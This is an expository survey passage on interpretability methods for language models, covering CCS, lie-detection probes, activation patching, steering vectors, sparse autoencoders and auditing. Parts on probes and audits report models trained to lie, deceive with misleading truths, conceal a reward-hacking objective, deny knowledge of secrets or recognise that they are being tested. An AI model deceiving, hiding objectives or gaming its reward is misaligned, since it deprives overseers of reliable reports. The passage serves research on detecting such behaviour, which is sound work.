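Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including ones on film reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. They left the model T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the datasets.

| Average accuracy (per cent) | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
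| CCS | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Probe trained on labels | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The calibrated answers were adjusted so that the model chose each option half of the time. The method used no labels and had no access to the model's answers, yet it was 4 points more accurate than the calibrated answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much from one prompt to another.

Burns and colleagues got their most exciting result from misleading prompts, which put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. It looked as if the model was imitating the errors but still represented the right answers, as people had hoped. A probe trained on one dataset also usually worked on others, even where the answers were "positive" and "negative" instead of "yes" and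 "no", which would not happen if its direction depended on the wording of one task.

Several details weaken the case. The misleading prompts failed to mislead most of the models. Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that prompts with correct answers had a similar effect to prompts with wrong ones, so the unusual format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy without leading it to imitate errors. CCS also kept its accuracy only on hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question. On states from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent. On GPT-J, the only GPT-type model of the six, CCS was less than 12 points above chance.

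The logic of negation also turned out to contribute little to the accuracy of CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without using any rule about negation. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two hidden states in each pair and got 70.1 per cent accuracy, against 71.2 for CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of hidden states and easy to find. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that it also suggests most of the accuracy comes from the paired texts.

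### What else satisfies the rules

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rules of CCS do not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, say whether it contains an even number of letters, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if not. A probe with

$$p^+=h(q),\qquad p^-=1-h(q)$$

has a loss of 0, because each pair matches one of the first two rows of the table above. A second theorem shows that, for any probe, there is another with the same loss that sorts the questions in any way one likes (they prove this for a slightly corrected loss).

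The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The first used film reviews, each followed by a sentence calling it positive or negative, with "Banana" added to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50 per cent when they were added. PCA and a clustering method sorted the prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, and some did so with 100 per cent accuracy.

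The arithmetic of the pairs explains how an irrelevant word can have this effect. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the hidden state by $d_B$ when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by $d_S$ when it ends in "Shed". Normalisation subtracts the average shift, $(d_B+d_S)/2$, which leaves

$$\pm\tfrac12\,(d_B-d_S)$$

with a plus for one word and a minus for the other. Truth leaves the same kind of two-sided pattern, and a method without labels picks up whichever pattern is larger.

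A real dataset is unlikely to have "Banana" added to it, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt said that Alice was an expert on film reviews and that she thought the review was positive, or negative, again at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A version of T5 tuned to follow instructions gave the same result, but only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end, rather than representing her opinion.

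In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion about the text. According to the prompt, she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for companies while still classifying other topics well. PCA and clustering mostly predicted the right answer. This case is closest to the real worry, because a model trained on human text would benefit from representing what various people believe, and any coherent set of beliefs follows the rules of negation.

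Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. They also report that Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency could never be enough to identify truth.

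A probe trained on labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the right answers remained decodable even when the other methods detected "Banana" or Alice's opinion instead. The results therefore do not show that models lack a representation of truth, but they do count against the claim that logic can replace labels. Researchers are left to choose between methods that may find the wrong feature and labels that extend only as far as human knowledge. In response, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) drew on decision theory and formal epistemology in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* to propose conditions that a representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

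### Wellbeing in one dimension

A probe can also predict the right labels without finding the concept they stand for. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, looked for wellbeing with a method close to the PCA version of CCS. They used the part of the ETHICS dataset that pairs scenarios, one of which people have judged more pleasant than the other. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums.

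The method put each pair of scenarios into a prompt such as "[S] is more pleasant than [T]", then swapped the scenarios and subtracted one resulting vector from the other. PCA reduced each difference to a single number. The method used labels only to decide whether a high number meant more pleasant or less pleasant.

With text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a text into 1,536 numbers, this single dimension identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7 per cent of the time. BERT-Large, trained on the labelled examples, scored 74.6 per cent. Freire and colleagues conclude that language models develop an implicit representation of human wellbeing without being trained to.

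The figure is the best result from 14 models and seven prompt templates, though with about 5,000 test pairs, luck could account for only a point or two of it. Its interpretation is less certain, because a direction that recorded only the tone of words such as "soft" and "hurt" would get the toothbrush pair right, and probably many others. Comparing the result with a simple count of pleasant and unpleasant words would have shown how much of it tone could not explain. Pairs in which cheerful words describe a miserable event would test the concept more directly, just as rewording sentences about coffee exposed weaknesses in GPT-3's moral judgements. Some of the templates also contained the word "pleasant", which specified what the model should compare.

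One reader objected more broadly that the dataset has little to do with human values. The reader described it as random questions sorted into categories by simplistic moral systems, and said that predicting the answers is about as relevant to values as predicting how long people watch Netflix. The reader added that knowing what people want is the easy part of making AI safe, and getting a system to care about it is the hard part. One of the researchers replied that whether a model can represent even a simple account of pleasure is still an empirical question. That is reasonable, but it supports a smaller claim than the one in the paper's title. The experiment found a direction that predicts which of two short scenarios Americans call more pleasant. Showing that the model has a representation of wellbeing that guides its behavior would also require showing that the direction tracks pleasantness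 and not just tone, that it tracks wellbeing and not just pleasantness, and that the model uses it.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use linear probes widely, often to detect lies and deception. The usual reason, given in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, is that a deceptive AI system can control what it writes but would find it much harder to control its internal states precisely. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. By 2026 researchers were looking for weaknesses in such detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) names two in its subtitle, "Role-Play Failures and Spurious Correlations", and both appeared earlier in the cases of Alice and the negated statements.

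Testing a lie detector requires a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?*, a study of four kinds of detector, found that most models previously trained to lie for such tests do not meet this standard. Its researchers trained 13 new ones whose written reasoning gave evidence of the hidden belief. Detection improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on hidden states or log-probabilities did much worse when the model had been trained to lie. This undermines the comparison between a model's internal states and a suspect's pulse, because training changes those states along with the model's words. The study concludes that existing detectors cannot support confident claims that a model is lying, though they may help in combination with other methods.

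Simpler methods are also hard to beat. Researchers at Anthropic asked models, including some trained to lie, to classify their own statements as truthful or not, and got an average AUROC of 0.82. They also tried truth probes, but their best technique, which reached 0.88, was prompting a model they had tuned for honesty.

Falsehood may also be the wrong thing to probe for when the goal is to detect deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that people can be deceived without being told anything false, and found that some open models reliably deceive this way by making misleading statements. For example, a seller who is asked whether a car is safe may truthfully answer "It passed its inspection last year" while hiding that the brakes have failed since. A probe that responds only to falsehood would miss this deception.

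Linear probes are appealing for monitoring a model in use because they need little computation. On a model the size of GPT-J, a probe at one layer needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs about six billion, so an operator could check every token of every conversation with almost no extra computation. But when deception is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million replies. An operator could not act on these alarms alone, but could use them to choose which replies to examine with a slower, more careful check.

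The short statements on which researchers usually train probes also differ from the conversations in which models are used. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a paper from February 2026, addresses this problem. If the direction that separates true from false at the start of a conversation no longer does so fifty turns later, a probe can fail without any sign in its output. An operator would therefore need to test the probe on labelled examples from long conversations too.

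## Interventions, sparse features and activation readers

In 2020 Nick Cammarata of OpenAI said that people should really be programming models like GPT-3 by manipulating their hidden layers, and that "prompts are a stand-in until we can". Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could access GPT-3's hidden layers, but a few NLP researchers had already started doing this with open models. Researchers have since learned to copy hidden states between prompts, add vectors to them, split them into features and have a model describe them in words. Each method fixed a weakness of the earlier probing, but the older methods have done better in several direct comparisons.

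### Activation patching

A probe detects information in a model's hidden state and a behavioural test measures the model's output, but neither shows how the hidden state affects the output. Activation patching does so by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

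1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the program saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" loses most of its probability.
3. In the patched run, the program repeats the corrupted run but replaces the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one. The remaining layers then run as usual.

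The effect of the state at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the probability it restores:

$$\text{effect}(i,l)=P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of where the information passes through the model.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. On average, the right answer had a probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected. The effect at the subject's name was surprising because it suggests that GPT-2 XL retrieves information about the Space Needle before it processes "is in downtown", the words that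 determine which fact is needed.

The pattern has exceptions, such as a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, where the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name. The results also depend on the strength of the noise, since weaker noise barely lowered the right answer's probability and left little to restore. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which studies a language model that is not a transformer, avoids noise by swapping the subject. One prompt asks what Michael Jordan played professionally, and the other asks the same about Pelé. If copying one state from the Jordan prompt makes "basketball" more likely in the Pelé prompt, that state carries information about the sport. Both prompts are ordinary text, so the model does not have to process input unlike anything in its training.

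### Two precedents from 2020

Many newcomers learned of activation patching from Meng and colleagues, but two papers from April 2020 had already applied it to language models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5 per cent and "she" 2.4 per cent. To test a single neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes in the sentence about the man. If the probability of "he" then rose relative to that of "she", the neuron carried part of the bias. A relatively small part of the network produced much of the effect.

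The other precedent shows more clearly what patching adds to a probe. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied whether BERT understands that "not" reverses an implication. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A BERT trained on a standard set of such inferences got 94.4 per cent right on examples without "not" and 2.2 per cent right on examples with it. After further training on negated sentences, it got 90.0 per cent right on negated sentences with new words.

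This score could mean that BERT first computes which of two words is more general and then reverses the result if the input contains "not". Probes could read the relation between the words at nearly all of the 36 places Geiger and colleagues tested, so they gave little evidence of which one, if any, BERT used. The researchers therefore swapped hidden states between examples. If a state stores the relation, swapping in one from an example with the opposite relation should reverse BERT's answer, and swapping in one from an example with the same relation should leave it unchanged.

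Geiger and colleagues made about seven million such swaps at one promising location. The largest group they found in which every swap had the predicted result contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. If the swaps had random effects, even a group of 20 would be extremely unlikely. This is good evidence that BERT uses the relation on some examples, but it leaves the great majority unexplained. They note that larger groups may exist, since they tested every pair at only one location and their search was not exhaustive.

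### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues also tried to confirm their map by editing the model. They had traced most of the effect at the subject's name to the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. If such a network works as a store of facts, its second weight matrix $W$ turns a "key" for the subject into a "value" that holds facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, ROME, finds the Space Needle's key $k_*$, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

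$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\hat W k_*=v_*$. The matrix $C$, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, keeps the disturbance to other facts small.

In a test of ROME with 7,500 false facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one nearly every time, and 96.4 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edits. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

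*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that patching results barely predict how well an edit at a given layer works, so ROME's success does not show that patching had found where facts are stored. The paper tested 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. If patching had found where they were stored, an edit at a given layer should have worked best for the facts that patching traced to that layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between patching effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

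ROME worked well at almost every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, including layers where patching showed no sign of the fact. The simplest explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the fact is stored. The patching results are still valid, because they concern which hidden states affect the answer, and Hase and colleagues accept patching as a reasonable way to locate information.

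### Steering vectors

Patching requires a saved state from a closely matched prompt. A steering vector can be added to almost any prompt. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, run a model on two short contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of hidden states from the other at a chosen layer. While the model processes a new prompt, they add a multiple of the difference to its hidden states at the same layer:

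$$h_l\;\leftarrow\;h_l+c\,\big(h_l^{\text{Love}}-h_l^{\text{Hate}}\big)$$

The number $c$ sets the strength. Subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common. If "Love" had the hidden state (3, 1) and "Hate" had (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0). The second number, which might represent that the prompt is a single capitalised word, would cancel out. The method needs only two prompts and no training, whereas earlier ways of finding such vectors used classifiers or a separate search for each vector.

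With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult instead produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In GPT-2 XL, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6, where more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without the vector. A wedding vector also made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings and hardly affected its predictions for other text, so it did more than insert the word "wedding" everywhere.

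Turner and colleagues presented the method as an answer to a weakness of prompting. A base model continues text plausibly, so a prompt can only elicit combinations of traits that would be plausible in its training text. If that text contains eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians but no eloquent mathematicians, there might be no prompt that makes the model write eloquent mathematics, even though it has learned both eloquence and mathematics. Adding a vector for eloquence might produce that combination. Their experiments dealt with topics, sentiment and toxic language, and did not test this argument.

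The practical gains in those experiments were modest. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but made the output somewhat less fluent and relevant. A prompting method raised the score to 0.200. But OPT is a base model, so this comparison is weak evidence about how well prompting works on a modern assistant.

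Steering shows that moving a hidden state in some direction changes the model's output, but not that the model uses that direction without the intervention. As with any intervention, a careful experiment also tries random vectors of the same length as a control.

Steering vectors also work better for some concepts and prompts than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes several refinements. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) averaged the difference over many pairs of examples, which reduces the influence of accidental features of any one pair. Another method is to learn which internal features a vector will change, then design a vector that mainly changes the desired feature.

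### Sparse autoencoders

Probes, patching and steering all require a researcher to have a concept in mind, so distinctions nobody has thought of go untested. Looking at single neurons does not solve this problem, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to list a model's concepts without researchers having to name them first.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state $h$, turns it into a long list of feature activations $f$, and uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

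$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average over many hidden states of

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the program can rebuild a state perfectly with fifty features at 0.2 each, or with an error of 0.1 using three features at 2, 1 and 0.5. The losses are 1.0 and 0.45, so training favours the three features. The columns of $W_d$ must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller.

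Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most and label the feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and studied a version with 4,096 features in detail. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated this feature. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers held the feature at a high value during text generation, the model wrote in Arabic. For this one concept, they had evidence that the information can be decoded and that changing it affects the output, without having to look for Arabic in advance.

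In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) reported similar results for two small Pythia models. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions were more accurate for their features than for single neurons or directions found by principal component analysis. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. When its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

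Such demonstrations are memorable, but they cover only a few features out of millions. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that much of the criticism of probes also applies to sparse autoencoders. The method relies on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions, and the features still need resource-intensive causal tests. Their labels need testing too, because a label based only on the texts that activate a feature most may not fit its weaker activations.

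### Having a model describe a hidden state

Activation readers have a language model describe a hidden state in words, whereas a probe tests for one thing and most lenses show one token at a time. Watkins did something similar when he put invented vectors into GPT-J and asked for definitions. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a general method that needs no training. The researchers take a hidden state from one prompt and patch it into another that gets the model to describe it. One such prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then a placeholder "x" whose hidden state they replace. When the state came from "Diana, Princess of Wales", readings from early layers described Wales, and readings from later layers described Diana herself. The model had apparently combined the words of the name over several layers.

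An ordinary model is not trained to read isolated hidden states, so it can describe them poorly. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, December 2025) therefore trains a model to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them. The training questions have known answers, for example about the text that produced the state. The researchers then tested these oracles on models that had learned a secret through extra training, including one that hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracles did better than every other method on three of four auditing tasks, although they had not been trained on hidden states from such models.

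A reader may give a fluent description of information that was not in the hidden state. If a state comes from a conversation about recipes, a reader that has detected only the topic could guess that the user is hungry. Researchers could control for this by giving the reader a random vector, a state from an unrelated text, or the original text with no hidden state. Tests with planted secrets rule out much of this guessing because the secret does not appear in the text, but researchers can score these tests only because they know the secret. In a real audit, nobody knows the correct answer beforehand, so a reader's answer is best used as a lead to check by other means.

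### Did the newer methods replace the old ones?

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, compared the methods directly on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features, which should have given sparse autoencoders an advantage. The detection test measured how well a method recognised text involving a concept, and the steering test measured how well it made the model include the concept in a reply. A language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three grades.

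| Method | Detection (average AUROC) | Steering (average score out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The older methods did best on both tests. Prompting was best at steering on average, followed by fine-tuning, and simple directions calculated from labelled examples were best at detecting concepts. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was the worst of these four methods at steering. The direction that best separates two groups of hidden states therefore may not make the model write about the concept, which is another reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as causal evidence.

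A language model wrote the test's example texts, with instructions to relate each reply to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Concepts may be easier to recognise in such texts than in natural writing. The test also covered only concepts that a prompt can name, which is the easiest case for prompting.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding probes built on sparse autoencoder features to a set of standard classifiers, such as logistic regression, improved results on 113 classification datasets. The tests included conditions where a good list of concepts ought to help most: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The sparse-feature probes did better on some datasets but brought no consistent improvement.

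In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. A single sparse feature did not fit even the training data well. A combination of about twenty features did, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of request. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

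Later work suggests that choosing the wrong features was part of the problem. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it. Few features did both well. Labels based on the texts that activate a feature describe only its response to the input, so choosing features by label often gives poor steering. Excluding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that sparse autoencoders can come close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, and that very sparse features may not be necessary for good steering.

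This "partial rebuttal", as Jørgensen and Hansen call it, shows that AxBench underestimated what sparse autoencoder features could do, but it does not restore the original case for them. The method selects and labels features with a supervised procedure, so it needs labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. The features also match LoRA but still trail prompting, which did better than LoRA on average in AxBench.

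A linear probe is therefore still the strongest baseline for detecting a concept that a researcher can name and find examples of, as a good prompt is for changing what a model writes. The negative results are much weaker evidence about searching for concepts that nobody has thought of, because every task tested began with a known concept. They also leave the case for patching largely unaffected, because researchers can use it to test causal claims that they can't test with a prompt or a probe.

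Cammarata's prediction has come true only in part. Researchers can now manipulate hidden layers, but few users have any reason to. One explanation, given in a reply from 2020, is that a new model has different hidden states, so someone who works with them has to start again, while a prompt in ordinary English usually carries over. Companies also trained their models to follow instructions, which made prompts far more effective than they had been on GPT-3.

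### What prompting still does in audits

An audit looks for problems that a model's developer may not know about, so the auditor cannot always say in advance which concept to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. Four teams are too few to tell how much the weights helped and how much the data did, but the result shows that prompting alone can miss something important.

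Prompting has done better in other tests. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information but deny knowing it. One model, for example, answered as if the user were a woman. The most effective technique overall was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, which is how people used GPT-3 in 2020. The technique seems to work because a model that has learned to refuse a question may not have learned to abandon an answer already begun.

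*AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models and succeeded most often with tools that used other models to write many varied prompts for the target. Tools that read hidden states sometimes helped, but several that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. The agent had to decide when to use a tool and whether to trust its output, which is harder than reading a result in an experiment designed around that tool.

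Much of the work that hobbyists did by hand in 2020 is now automatic. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one model hold long conversations with the model under test and another grade the transcripts. This removes some of the old problems, since the program keeps every conversation and applies the same standard to all of them. The model under test may still recognise that it is being tested. Hidden states can help with this, as in the Jacobian lens experiments that removed the directions for words like "fake". Those experiments needed both the prompts, which produced the situation, and the intervention, which changed how the model interpreted it.

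### The dispute over rediscovery

As the newer methods spread in 2023, several NLP researchers complained in public posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe collected, that people from the mechanistic interpretability community were presenting old ideas as new. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper on reading and controlling hidden states as important but wrote that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Michael Saxon complained about people who study language models without engaging seriously with the NLP literature, and Yoav Artzi and Shauli Ravfogel each said that particular findings were not new.

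The history of activation patching supports the complaint. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, credited the technique to the paper by Meng and colleagues. That paper cites Vig and colleagues as the source of its approach, so the credit was lost in later accounts of the research. Belinkov is an author of both papers. Many tutorials covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward, so a newcomer could easily miss older work. Sparse codes for word meanings also dated back to at least 2018 in NLP. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledged earlier work, including the word-vector arithmetic that had been popular in NLP since 2013.

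By 2019 NLP researchers had developed controls for probes, such as random labels. Sparse autoencoders attracted a great deal of work from late 2023, but the large comparisons with simple baselines came only in 2025. If researchers had paid attention to the older literature earlier, they might have made those comparisons sooner, as well as giving earlier work its due credit, though nobody can say how much sooner.

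The newcomers published on forums partly because forums were quick and partly because the NLP conferences' rules on sharing papers before review discouraged some of them from submitting. Some of their work was new. Research on induction heads, for example, explained how pairs of attention heads work together, while earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with much of the field's popularity and energy.

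The two groups have since moved closer together. The BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and organisers from both groups ran a workshop on the subject at a major machine learning conference in 2024. Many NLP researchers now call their own work "mechanistic", in the broadest of the word's four senses, partly because students and funders look for the term. Geiger and Potts, who had swapped hidden states in BERT in 2020, co-wrote AxBench, and Belinkov co-wrote one of the papers that defended sparse autoencoders against AxBench.
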